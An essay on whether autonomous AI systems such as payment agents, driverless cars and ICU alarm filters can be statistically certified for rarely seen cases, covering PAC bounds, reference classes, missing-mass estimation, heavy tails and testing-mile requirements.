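# Can AI systems be certified to act alone in rarely seen cases?

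## What would it mean to certify a rarely seen decision?

Certifying a product means vouching, on stated evidence, that it meets a standard. Regulators certify aircraft, nuclear reactors and medical devices before the public relies on them, and the evidence normally includes a long record of tests or past use. Systems that carry out decisions by themselves, such as driverless cars, hospital monitors and payment agents built on language models, are harder to certify this way. They handle common situations so often that their logs contain enough data to measure how frequently they fail. Other situations come up a few times a year, or have not come up yet, so the logs contain almost no data on them.

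A decision is a single choice by a system that changes something outside it, such as paying an invoice, braking or silencing an alarm. A rare case is a kind of situation for which the system's record holds few or no observations. A system acts alone when it carries out a decision without a person approving it first. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) similarly defines an autonomous system as one that can make its own decisions and act on them without human supervision. The boundary is not sharp. For example, a payment agent might act alone on small invoices and ask about large ones. A system's fallback is what happens when it does not act alone, whether it stops, follows a simpler rule or asks a person.

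### A payment agent and its thirty cases

In October 2026, Visa and two billing-software firms, BILL and Billtrust, launched the first live pilot in which AI agents pay invoices end to end through suppliers' websites (Bramwell, *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot*, 2026). The agents pay only approved invoices, but no person authenticates the payment itself, according to Business Standard's *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments* (2026). Many businesses are still wary. In a survey of 2,474 small and mid-size firms, 31% wanted AI from their bank to track bills and expenses, and 21% wanted it to pay bills (cited in PYMNTS, *AI Agents Start Paying Invoices Inside Supplier Portals*, 2026).

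Consider an imaginary agent with wider powers. It makes 1,000,000 decisions a year for a large company, nearly all of them about ordinary payments. About ten times a year, a supplier merges with another firm and a letter asks the company to send all future payments to a new bank account. The agent decides whether to redirect them. After three years, the log holds 3,000,000 decisions. Thirty are decisions about such requests, and none went wrong. The company would like to let the agent keep handling these requests without asking anyone.

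### The parts of a certificate

Thirty cases without a failure are a record. A certificate is a stated bound on failure, and it has four parts:

- The claim is the bound itself, for example that the agent fails in at most 1 case in 1,000.
- The population is the set of cases that the bound covers.
- The confidence level is how reliably the method behind the bound produces a true one.
- The assumptions are whatever has to hold in the world for the calculation to apply.

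In *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, the assurance company DNV warns that "we did not observe failures in this sample" can mislead, because ordinary testing may miss the unlikely conditions that make a system fail. DNV prefers a statement of the form "with 99.9% confidence, the failure probability is no greater than this figure", with the assumptions listed next to it. Statisticians call this a PAC bound, for "probably approximately correct".

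In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a public authority set both the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs the certificate covers. A statistical test would then check whether the system meets that standard. They base this on aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. The test covers only the system's own errors, not deliberate attacks. For account redirection, that exclusion would remove most of the certificate's value, because the company's main risk is a forged letter.

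Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, work out a complete certificate for agents of this type. They give a wired payment as an example of an irreversible action. A filter between the language model and its tools lets through only permitted actions, and one action, "halt", is always available and hands control to a person. They use logs to estimate what follows each action in each situation, put a margin of error around every estimate, and compute the highest probability of irreversible harm that the margins allow.

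| Part | Baheri and Wei | A certificate for account redirection |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The agent causes irreversible harm during a task with at most a chosen probability | The agent redirects payments to a wrong account in at most 1 case in 1,000 |
| Population | Tasks of limited length, with any language model behind the filter | Requests that reach this company after a merger |
| Confidence | A level that the user chooses | 95% |
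| Assumptions | A few yes-or-no facts capture all that matters for the next step; stopping is always possible; the tools respond alike to every model; the list of possible outcomes is complete | Future requests resemble past ones; outcomes do not depend on each other; the company notices every failure |

Where the logs contain too few observations of an action, the method allows any outcome on the list to have any probability. The certificate stays valid, but the action now counts as being as dangerous as its worst outcome, and the filter may have to forbid it. This caution helped in a file-system test with a hazard that was absent from the logs. The filter kept within its bound, while a baseline that treated the logged frequencies as the true probabilities certified the system as safe and then failed.

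### Average and case-specific guarantees

Suppose the company finds 150 failures, all in ordinary payments, among its 3,000,000 decisions. It can then certify with high confidence that the agent fails less than once in 10,000 decisions. This is an average guarantee (statisticians say "marginal"), which holds over all cases together. It would still hold if the agent had got every redirection wrong, since the count would have risen only from 150 to 180.

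A case-specific ("conditional") guarantee bounds the failure rate within one kind of case. For redirections, only the thirty count as evidence, and the tightest bound they support at 95% confidence is just under 10%. The average failure rate over all decisions cannot tighten that bound enough. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (2026) explains that, for models of a system's behaviour, an error of size ε over all cases can grow to about ε/w inside an event of probability w. Redirections make up 1 decision in 100,000. To get a 1% bound on redirections from the average alone, the company would have to show that the agent fails at most once in 10,000,000 decisions of any sort, which three years without a failure would not show.

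In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) derive both kinds of guarantee from the same data. They divide a system's operating conditions into situations, such as rain at night, and estimate the failure rate for each one separately, with its own uncertainty. The average weights each situation by how often it occurs, so a rare one barely affects it. In a test on software that detects people in road images, the separate estimates revealed weaknesses in particular situations and gaps in the data that a single pooled failure rate hid.

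The same thing happens in hospital data. Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, studied software that silences false alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm. Their certificate guarantees, with 95% confidence, that at most 5% of silenced alarms are genuine. The software met this limit over all patients, but not for the 6% of evaluated alarms that lacked a usable pulse signal. Of the alarms it silenced in that group, 16 of 213 (7.5%) were genuine, compared with 180 of 6,133 (2.9%) where every signal was present. The same alarms recur across repeated runs, so these counts overstate the evidence, though the direction was the same in every run. The result doesn't violate the guarantee, which didn't cover the subgroup separately. Alarms without a usable pulse signal are also far more common than a case that occurs 1 time in 100,000.

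How much this matters depends on what a failure costs. For each kind of case,

expected harm per year = frequency × failure rate × severity,

and the total is the sum over all kinds. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, define residual risk along these lines, as the average of a safety score over all scenarios. If the score is simply 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, severity drops out and only the failure rate remains.

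Suppose an ordinary wrong payment costs the company $100 to fix, and a wrong redirection costs $500,000 because months of payments go to a thief. Fifty ordinary failures a year cost $5,000. Wrong redirections cost an average of $500 a year if the agent fails in 1 case in 10,000, and $50,000 if it fails in 1 in 100. Thirty cases without a failure are consistent with either rate.

### Who decides that the thirty cases are one kind?

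The count of thirty depends on a decision by someone at the company that redirections after a merger belong together. The set of cases treated as the same kind when working out a failure rate is called the reference class, and how to choose it is an old problem in the philosophy of probability. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) adapts a definition of the problem from Hájek's *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007). The problem arises when one individual belongs to several classes that have different rates, and no class contains another. In an example the paper borrows, 99% of the people at a rodeo did not pay, but the share was 10% among the Boy Scouts and a third among the Canadians. One attendee, Alfred, is a Canadian former Boy Scout. The class that fits him best contains only Alfred, so it can't be used to work out a rate.

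Redirections pose the same difficulty. The company could widen the class to all changes of bank account, which might give it 12,000 cases, most of them from suppliers that merely switched banks. Or it could narrow the class to foreign mergers that involve an unfamiliar buyer and are announced by email. Three yes-or-no features like these divide the thirty cases into eight groups, with fewer than four cases each on average. *Conditional Validity for Adaptive Modality Acquisition* (2026) allows the finest division in which every group still has enough cases.

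Separate guarantees also require more cases per group, because each additional guarantee is another chance to issue a false one by luck. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate how many cases are needed to certify that a system is wrong at most 10% of the time when it is actually wrong 5% of the time. For an 80% chance of obtaining the certificate, a single group needs 179 cases. With fifty groups, each needs 450, or 22,500 in total.

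The most important division is between genuine and forged letters. If all thirty letters were genuine, an agent that approved every request would have the same clean record. There would then be thirty observations of letters in general but none of forged letters.

Roth and Tolbert are fairly optimistic about the problem when there are many predictions. If two models disagree about a large part of a population, the cases on which they disagree can serve as a test, and at least one model will fail it. I don't expect this to help the company, because two models of its agent could disagree about every redirection and the test would still have only thirty cases.

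### Independence, exchangeability and confidence

Turning thirty clean cases into a bound also requires assumptions about how the cases relate to each other and to the future. One assumption is that the cases are independent, meaning that, once the failure rate is fixed, the outcome of one case carries no information about another's. Suppose one conglomerate bought twelve of the suppliers and sent twelve nearly identical letters. An agent that read the first correctly would almost certainly read the other eleven correctly, so the thirty cases would count as only about nineteen independent ones. The hospital alarms have the same problem because 5,037 of them come from 2,260 recordings, and alarms from one recording share a patient and a device. Syed and Yasaei therefore repeated their analysis using whole recordings as the unit. No verdict changed, but they treat this as a sensitivity check,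 not a second certificate.

Exchangeability is a weaker assumption, which requires only that shuffling past and future cases would not change their joint probabilities. Cards drawn from a well-shuffled pack are exchangeable because every order is equally likely, but they are not independent, because drawing an ace first makes an ace on the second draw less likely. For the payment agent, exchangeability fails if the company replaces the language model or if thieves learn which letters get through. He et al. distinguish conditions that do not react to the system, such as the weather, from adversarial conditions, which do, and suggest assuming a reasonable worst case for the adversarial ones. Baheri and Wei's certificate remains valid when the model changes, but it does not cover surroundings that adapt to the agent's identity.

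Confidence describes the method, not the agent. If the company could repeat the same three years many times, with a fresh draw of cases each time, a 95% method would give a bound below the true failure rate in at most 5% of the repetitions. This guarantee holds only if the company chooses the method beforehand, so Priye and colleagues require it to fix the grouping of cases, among other things, before it draws the sample. A company that searches its log for kinds of decision without a failure will find many by luck, and the 95% does not apply to them.

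### Four kinds of rarity

Cases can be rare for different reasons, and the reason determines what evidence anyone could still collect.

- Some cases are rare in service but easy to stage. The company can write a thousand merger letters, half of them forged, and send them to a copy of the agent that controls no real money. The scarcity disappears, and what remains open is whether the staged letters resemble real ones.
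- Some cases are reproducible only in simulation, because staging them would be too dangerous or too expensive. Multi-vehicle crashes and reactor accidents are of this kind. The evidence is then only as good as the simulator, and He and colleagues warn that differences between simulated and real conditions can lead testers to underestimate the risk.
- Some cases are known in kind but without data. The company can imagine a merger in the middle of a banking collapse, but it has no records of one and no model it trusts. *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (2026) proves a limit for control systems that move away from all their data. A certifier cannot have a bound that is correct for every system consistent with the data, a bound of finite width, and complete freedom from assumptions about behaviour where data are missing. It can have at most two of them. Testing elsewhere does not help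 either: by the analysis in *AI Harness* (2026), a certificate computed over a test distribution does not certify states to which that distribution gives no weight.
- Some cases nobody has foreseen. They appear on no list, so no one can stage, simulate or make assumptions about them in particular. In the method of Baheri and Wei, leaving a possible outcome off the list breaks the guarantee, whereas adding a superfluous one only loosens it.

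Certification may therefore be possible for some kinds of rare case and not for others, even when the company's log describes them the same way. A request to redirect payments that uses a clumsy forgery is easy to stage in a test, but one that relies on a fraud nobody has invented yet is not. The log would record both as a change of bank account after a merger.

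## Does most of the harm lie in rare cases?

If failures in rare cases did little harm, the payment company could leave those cases uncertified and lose almost nothing. Many safety engineers think the opposite, that most of the harm from a mature system comes from situations it hardly ever meets. Expected harm is frequency times failure rate times severity, so their argument needs a premise about each factor and a further one about repairs:

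1. Rare kinds of case are so numerous that together they make up a meaningful share of all decisions.
2. A system fails more often in rare cases than in common ones, because its designers had few examples to train and test it on.
3. A failure in a rare case costs at least as much as a failure in a common one.
4. Engineers find and repair the common failures first, so the rare ones make up a growing share of those that remain.

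The conclusion is that, once a system has been in use for some time, most of the remaining harm lies in rare cases.

### Ten thousand rare kinds

An agent might make 1,000,000 decisions a year and face 10,000 possible kinds of rare case, each of which arises once in 10,000,000 decisions. Each kind is a hundred times rarer than the merger letters, but together they make up 1 decision in 1,000 (10,000 × 1/10,000,000). The agent would therefore handle about 1,000 rare cases a year, nearly all of different kinds.

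Rare cases can produce most of the failures even if they make up only a thousandth of the work. If the agent fails in 1 of every 20,000 ordinary decisions, it has about 50 ordinary failures a year. A 5% failure rate in rare cases would add another 50, and a 10% rate would add 100. By pooling the 1,000 rare cases and reviewing each decision, the company could get a decent estimate of the average failure rate across them, but it would learn almost nothing about any single kind.

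Most of the rare kinds are also missing from the log. The chance that a given kind has not come up after a year's 1,000,000 decisions is (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 90%. Kinds the agent has never encountered therefore still account for about 90% of the probability of rare cases. After ten years, they account for about 37%.

The missing mass is the total probability of all kinds not yet seen. In this example it is about 9 in 10,000 after the first year. The standard estimate, called Good-Turing, which I. J. Good published in 1953, is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. The agent's log would contain about 952 of the rare kinds, 905 of them once, and 905/1,000,000 is again about 9 in 10,000. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) explains the estimate as a test that leaves one observation out. Deleting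 a decision from the log removes its kind only if that kind occurred once. The share of such decisions therefore estimates how often the next decision will be of a new kind.

The answer depends on the reference class. If the company treats every letter as its own kind, each kind appears once, so the estimated missing mass is 100%. If it files all the letters under "change of bank account", the estimate for them is zero.

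Mossel and Ohannessian also prove that no method can estimate the missing mass to a fixed relative accuracy for every possible distribution, however much data it uses. Their proof builds pairs of distributions that can produce the same log. Suppose that groups of cases have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and that each group after the first contains two kinds of case, one three times as likely as the other, but we don't know which is more likely. Now suppose the log contains every kind up to the first member of some pair, and nothing beyond it. The missing mass is 40% larger if the unseen member of that pair is the more likely one. The log is the same either way, so any method gives the same estimate for both distributions and is wrong about at least one. Mossel and Ohannessian show that the probability of getting such a log stays above a fixed positive value as the sample grows.

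The proof guarantees errors of only about 1 part in 10,000, so the theorem rules out a universal guarantee but doesn't show that estimates are usually poor. Earlier work had shown that Good-Turing is accurate to within a small absolute margin for any distribution. That result is less useful here because the margin shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations. After 1,000,000 decisions, it is on the order of 1 in 1,000, as large as the missing mass itself.

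Good-Turing reaches a fixed relative accuracy if we assume that the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that very rare kinds together carry a substantial share of the probability. The unseen part is therefore easiest to measure when it is large. Good-Turing fails when the probabilities fall geometrically, as in the proof.

### Driving, failing and fixing

A company might hope to work through its rare cases by repairing each failure as it appears. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, argues that this can stop working. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compares two driverless cars that each meet an unsafe surprise about once every million miles:

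- One car can meet 100 kinds of surprise, each arising once in 100 million miles. In a billion miles of testing, every kind comes up about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all.
- The other can meet 100,000 kinds, each arising once in 100 billion miles. A billion miles reveals only 1% of them, and fixing those increases the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

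Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, also from 2018, concludes that a heavy tail of surprises could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety through a simple "drive/fail/fix" process.

Both cars would meet about 1,000 surprises during the test, so their failure rates would look the same. But one car's list would contain 100 kinds of surprise that keep recurring, while the other's would contain nearly 1,000 different kinds. Good-Turing measures this pattern, and a company can look for it in its own failure reports.

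In 2018 Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide about the real world, but by 2026 he expected a heavy tail. He points out in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that ordinary things can combine into unusual situations. A car at a stop sign should drive on after a pedestrian leaning on the pole has crossed, but it should stay put if the person is a construction worker holding the sign. Combinations like these multiply the kinds of unusual situations. Koopman adds that training a car on a known problem might not fix it. He suspects the cause is end-to-end learning, which makes sophisticated behaviour easier to obtain but unwanted behaviour harder to remove.

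Part of Koopman's argument is true by definition, however. He defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, even if it is common on the road, and treats every mistake not caused by faulty equipment as an edge case. Nearly all failures therefore occur in edge cases, whether or not those situations are rare on the road.

The distinction matters for Koopman's example of school buses. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, issued a software recall in December 2025 because its cars could slow or stop for a school bus and then pass it while the bus's red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo said it had finished updating the affected cars that November. A year later the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a query into 2,895 vehicles and said most of the incidents had happened after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles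 over school bus safety violations* (2026). Koopman also cites a WIRED report that a school district tried and failed to help train the cars to stop.

This evidence has gaps. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the query is not a finding and that the total number of incidents is not public. Schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, but Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026). These counts don't give a failure rate without the number of stopped buses the cars met. A larger fleet or closer attention could also have raised the later count.

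Even taken at face value, the incidents don't resemble the car with 100,000 kinds of surprise. A stopped school bus is a familiar sight with its own traffic rules, and the same failure kept recurring. The case is evidence that repairs can fail, but we can learn little from it about how many kinds of surprise remain unseen.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that a repair may also introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much this can reduce reliability. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, therefore describes a conservative policy of treating repaired software as new and counting only its experience since the last fix. Under that policy, retraining the payment agent after a wrong redirection would reset its record of thirty clean cases to zero.

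### Faults that surface once in 5,000 years

Successful repairs bring diminishing returns too, because frequent faults tend to show up first. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini give for a command-and-control system, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 seconds after 6,380 seconds of testing and repair. After 74,364 seconds, nearly twelve times as much testing, it had risen to 1,054 seconds, less than four times as long.

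The best-known data on how faults differ come from Edward Adams, who in 1984 published an analysis of problem reports on IBM software. He sorted the faults in nine products by how long each would take to surface on average. In every product, about a third of the faults were in the rarest class, with an average of 60,000 months, or 5,000 years of use. Littlewood reprints the figures. For the first product, dividing each class's share of the faults by its average time to surface gives its share of the failures:

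| A fault in this class surfaces about once in | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 34.2% | 0.7% |
| 1,600 years | 28.8% | 1.7% |
| 500 years | 17.8% | 3.4% |
| 160 years | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| 50 years | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| 16 years | 2.1% | 12.7% |
| 5 years | 1.2% | 23.1% |
| 1.6 years | 0.7% | 42.5% |

Most failures, then, come from the few faults that cause failures often. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, overlooks this when he infers from the same data that testing can find the faults behind at most two-thirds of failures. The third of faults that he expects testing to miss cause less than 1% of failures. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, correctly read Adams as showing that a small proportion of faults causes most failures in use.

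Rare cases account for much of the failure rate only if the number of kinds grows about as fast as the frequency of each one falls. With each step up Adams's table, each fault occurs about 3.2 times less often, but the number of faults grows by a factor of at most 2.4, so the rarer classes contribute less. From Koopman's first car to his second, each surprise becomes 1,000 times rarer and the number of kinds becomes 1,000 times larger, so the total rate stays the same.

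Suppose IBM had repaired every fault except those in the two rarest classes. Rare faults would then have caused all the remaining failures, but the failure rate would have fallen to 2.4% of what it was. The premise about repairs therefore supports a claim about what share of the harm comes from rare cases, but not about the total harm, which could be very small.

These numbers are limited evidence. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, calls the data set tiny, although it is one of the few public ones that record how much customers used the software. Customer reports are also a poor source of information on faults rarer than the rarest class. *Modeling the Incidence of Postrelease Errors in Software* gives rare errors more importance, arguing that individually unlikely errors often add up to a significant failure rate. The number of machines also matters, because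 a fault that appears once in 5,000 years on one machine will appear about once a year across 5,000 machines.

### When a few losses make up most of the total

These comparisons count every failure equally, however much harm it does. But losses can also have a heavy tail, in which a few enormous ones make up much of the total, and past averages then predict future losses poorly.

Suppose 999 out of 1,000 wrong redirections cost $10,000 each, and the remaining one costs $100 million because thieves use the same trick on every large supplier. The true average is about $110,000. A company that has suffered 50 such losses has a 95% chance of having seen only small ones, and it will then estimate the average at $10,000. If it has seen a large one, it will estimate more than $2 million. Across many companies, the estimates are right on average, but most companies will get a figure that is far too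 low.

The same thing happens with smoother distributions. In a power law, the chance that a loss exceeds x times the minimum is x^(−α), and a smaller α means a heavier tail. With α = 2, the largest thousandth of losses accounts for about 3% of the expected total. With α = 1.1, it accounts for 53%. At α = 1 or below, the mean is infinite, so the average of past losses does not converge. Real losses have a maximum, such as everything the company owns, but a record of ordinary size may contain no loss close to it. In a parallel to their main theorem, Mossel and Ohannessian prove that no method can learn the probability that the next observation will exceed all previous ones to a fixed relative accuracy for every distribution.

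Heavy tails also appear in driving. In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) used recordings of human and automated driving from the United States, Europe and China to train a neural network to predict vehicles' acceleration and the uncertainty of each prediction. Actual accelerations differed from the predictions by more than five predicted standard deviations about 71,000 times as often, on average, as a bell curve implied, while a power law came close to the observed frequency. The 71,000 figure depends partly on how well the network predicted its own uncertainty, and sudden braking does not always lead to a crash. But a safety test that assumes bell-curve behaviour will generate far too few extreme manoeuvres.

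None of this shows that the largest losses come from the rarest kinds of case, since an ordinary invoice with a misplaced decimal point could also ruin a company. The tail argument works only if there is a reason for rarer cases to do more harm. There is one for payment redirections, because a single decision changes where all future payments to a supplier go. Harm can also increase when many machines meet the same rare case at once, as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco blackout.

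In the school bus cases, severe harm is so far only a possibility. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Koopman argues that a dangerous event is still a safety problem when nobody gets hurt, because good luck is less likely to hold as such events become more numerous. That seems right for a growing fleet, though it doesn't quantify the expected harm.

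### Ordinary causes

Human driving is the best evidence against the view that most of the harm lies in rare cases. In 2024, 39,254 people died on US roads, or 1.19 for every 100 million miles driven, according to Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error*. Crashes involving distraction killed 3,208 of them, about 8%. In NHTSA's yearly counts, drunk driving and speeding are each typically involved in about three in ten deaths, and some deaths involve both. Drivers, police and engineers have known about all of these causes for decades.

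A death once every 84 million miles is a rare outcome, but it can happen in a common kind of case. Koopman compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots, which a sample of a million tickets will probably miss. A winning ticket looks like any other before the draw. Similarly, most drunk drivers get home without killing anyone, and the few who do kill someone need not have met an unusual situation. Assessing this type of harm requires more data about common situations, which are easy to observe.

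Automated vehicles also have weaknesses in everyday driving. Skeptic cites a 2024 study that compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles. The automated and assisted vehicles generally did better, but they had higher odds of an accident at dawn and dusk and while turning. The study mixes driverless cars with cars whose drivers remain in charge, so it doesn't isolate how machines perform when driving alone.

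Rare cases can still come to cause most of the harm once a machine removes the ordinary causes. A robotaxi does not drink or text, and Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Skeptic lists closed construction zones on freeways among the cars' publicised failures. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles over that problem after 13 incidents, none of which involved a crash or injury. Skeptic also argues that one software update can correct a whole fleet, whereas human drivers have to learn one at a time. The school-bus incidents show that this advantage depends on checking that the update worked.

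Whether rare cases cause most of the harm therefore depends on the system and on how much harm its failures do. The payment company can calculate the threshold for its merger letters. At the costs assumed earlier, if the agent fails on 1 in 1,000 redirection requests, the ten requests a year account for as much expected harm as all 999,990 ordinary payments. At any higher failure rate they account for more, and thirty clean cases are far too few to rule out such a rate.

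## How many trials does a claim about a rare decision take?

Thirty correct redirections in a row are weak evidence that an agent is reliable, because an unreliable agent would often produce them too. If an agent gets each request wrong with probability p, and the requests are independent, it gets n in a row right with probability (1 − p)^n. An agent that fails 1 time in 20 therefore has a 21% chance of getting all thirty right.

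A bound with 95% confidence rules out every failure rate at which a clean record would be less than 5% likely. The highest rate that remains is the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For thirty cases, p is 9.5%. For longer records, statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the bound at about 3/n. It works because ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. To certify that the agent fails in at most 1 case in 1,000, the company needs 2,995 clean cases, which takes about 300 years at ten cases a year.

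The 2,995 cases are a minimum. If the agent fails one, the company needs about 4,740 in total. A good agent can also fail the test through bad luck. If its true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, half of what the certificate allows, it has only a 22% chance of getting through all 2,995 without a failure. At 1 in 10,000, it has a 74% chance.

### Certifying many rare kinds at once

The agent faces 10,000 other kinds of rare case, each of which comes up about once in ten years. Suppose the company wants a bound of 1 in 1,000 for every kind, with 95% confidence that all 10,000 bounds are true. The simplest method divides the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the bounds, so each is allowed a 5-in-a-million chance of being false. Each kind then needs ln(0.000005)/ln(0.999), or about 12,200 clean cases.

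That is only four times as many as for a single kind, because the number needed per kind grows with the logarithm of the number of kinds. But a case of one kind does not count towards any other, so the company needs 122 million rare cases in all. At one case of each kind per decade, collecting them would take 122,000 years.

Pooling the kinds of case would require only three years without a failure, at 1,000 cases a year, but it would bound only the average failure rate across kinds. The agent could get every case of ten kinds wrong and still meet that bound.

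### When the same cases train and test the agent

These counts also assume that the company settled on its agent before looking at the cases. Suppose its engineers instead try 1,000 versions of the agent's instructions on the thirty letters and keep one that makes no mistakes. With so many candidates, a bad one could easily have passed by luck. Dividing the 5% among all 1,000 raises the bound from 9.5% to 28%. In general, if developers choose among H candidates and the chosen one has no failures in n cases, its failure rate is at most

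(ln H + ln(1/δ)) / n,

where δ is the permitted chance of a false bound. This is a basic PAC bound.

A neural network has too many possible settings to count in this way. PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, replace the count with a measure of how much the network learned from the data. Before training, the developer spreads probability over the possible settings. Training shifts that probability towards settings that did well, and a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures the size of the shift. If the trained system makes no mistakes on n cases, one standard version bounds its failure rate at about

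(KL + ln(2√n/δ)) / n.

With a KL of 10, bounding the failure rate at 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes about 18,600 cases, six times as many as for an agent chosen beforehand. Strictly, the bound applies to a system that picks its settings at random from the trained distribution. The advantage is that the developer can use every case for both training and certification. The developer could instead set some cases aside for a final test and use the simpler zero-failure bound, but the agent couldn't learn from those cases.

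Neither type of PAC bound solves the problem of rare cases, because both guarantee only average performance over the distribution the sample came from. A random sample of 18,600 of the company's decisions would probably contain no redirections.

### A million years of testing

Flight-control engineers faced this arithmetic decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for ten billion hours on average before it fails. Waiting for a single failure would take about 1,141,550 years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. A test with no failures would have to run three times as long to establish that failure rate with 95% confidence.

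Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two ways around the problem. One is to repair faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. They fitted a curve to one program's failure probability per input, which had fallen from 98% after one repair to 0.08% after six. The curve implied that 23 repairs would be enough, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

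The other is to have several teams write the same program separately and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, two of them will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But testers can't confirm independence at that level without the testing they hoped to avoid. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more joint failures than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini's explanation is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, the input is probably a hard one and the other versions are more likely to fail too. The same would probably happen if the payment company had three language models read each letter, since a forgery good enough to fool one is more likely than usual to fool the others.

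Littlewood and Strigini, also in 1993, reached a similar conclusion about testing with a different argument. They argued that an observer who has no prior belief about the failure rate, and who sees a system run for some time without failing, should give even odds that it will run at least that long again without a failure. To have even odds of a billion more hours without failure, the observer must therefore first see a billion hours without one, which is about 114,000 years. By the same reasoning, the payment agent's three years without a failure justify even odds of three more.

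These results are less discouraging for systems that seldom act and are quick to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to 1.3 years. They set this exception aside because flight controls receive about ten inputs a second, but it fits the payment agent well. At one minute per letter, the agent could process 2,995 staged letters in about 50 hours. The resulting bound would apply only to letters like the staged ones, and someone would have to know the right answer to each.

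### Driving to safety

Road tests of driverless cars can't be sped up in the same way. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure formula to them in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. The American death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

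Cars that sometimes fail need far more miles:

| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, after a test without failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than this, if the cars are really 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

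In the last row, a car that really is 20% better has an 80% chance of passing. The 100 cars would need about 500 years to complete this test for deaths. If the cars were only 5% better, they would need 215 billion miles, which would take nearly 10,000 years.

Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot "drive their way to safety". They recommend adding simulation and other methods to road tests, running pilot studies, and having regulators revise rules as evidence comes in. By their figures, claims about more common outcomes take far fewer miles. A few million miles are enough to draw some conclusions about injuries, because human drivers injure people about 70 times as often as they kill them.

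### Adding what the company already believes

The zero-failure formula leaves out everything the company knew before the test. An assessor may have good reasons to expect a system to be safe, such as a simple emergency brake that engineers have checked thoroughly. Bayesian statistics can include such reasons, but it normally requires a probability distribution over all possible failure rates. Few assessors can justify a particular distribution, and when the test produces no failures, the result depends heavily on the distribution's shape.

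*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only a partial belief, for example "I am 90% confident that this car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers." Many distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

For a record without failures, the worst distribution is simple. It puts the 90% exactly at the goal and the other 10% just above the limit that the company wants to rule out. Clean miles then favour the safe possibility as slowly as they can. The odds start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1, which is 95% confidence. Each mile multiplies them by a factor that depends on the gap between the two failure rates, so the number of miles is

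ln(19/9) / (limit − goal).

If the limit is the human death rate and the goal is a hundredth of that rate, the assessor needs 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence that the goal has been met needs 476 million miles.

The 95% here is how strongly the assessor should believe the claim, given the starting belief, whereas the 95% in RAND's calculation is how often the method avoids giving a false bound.

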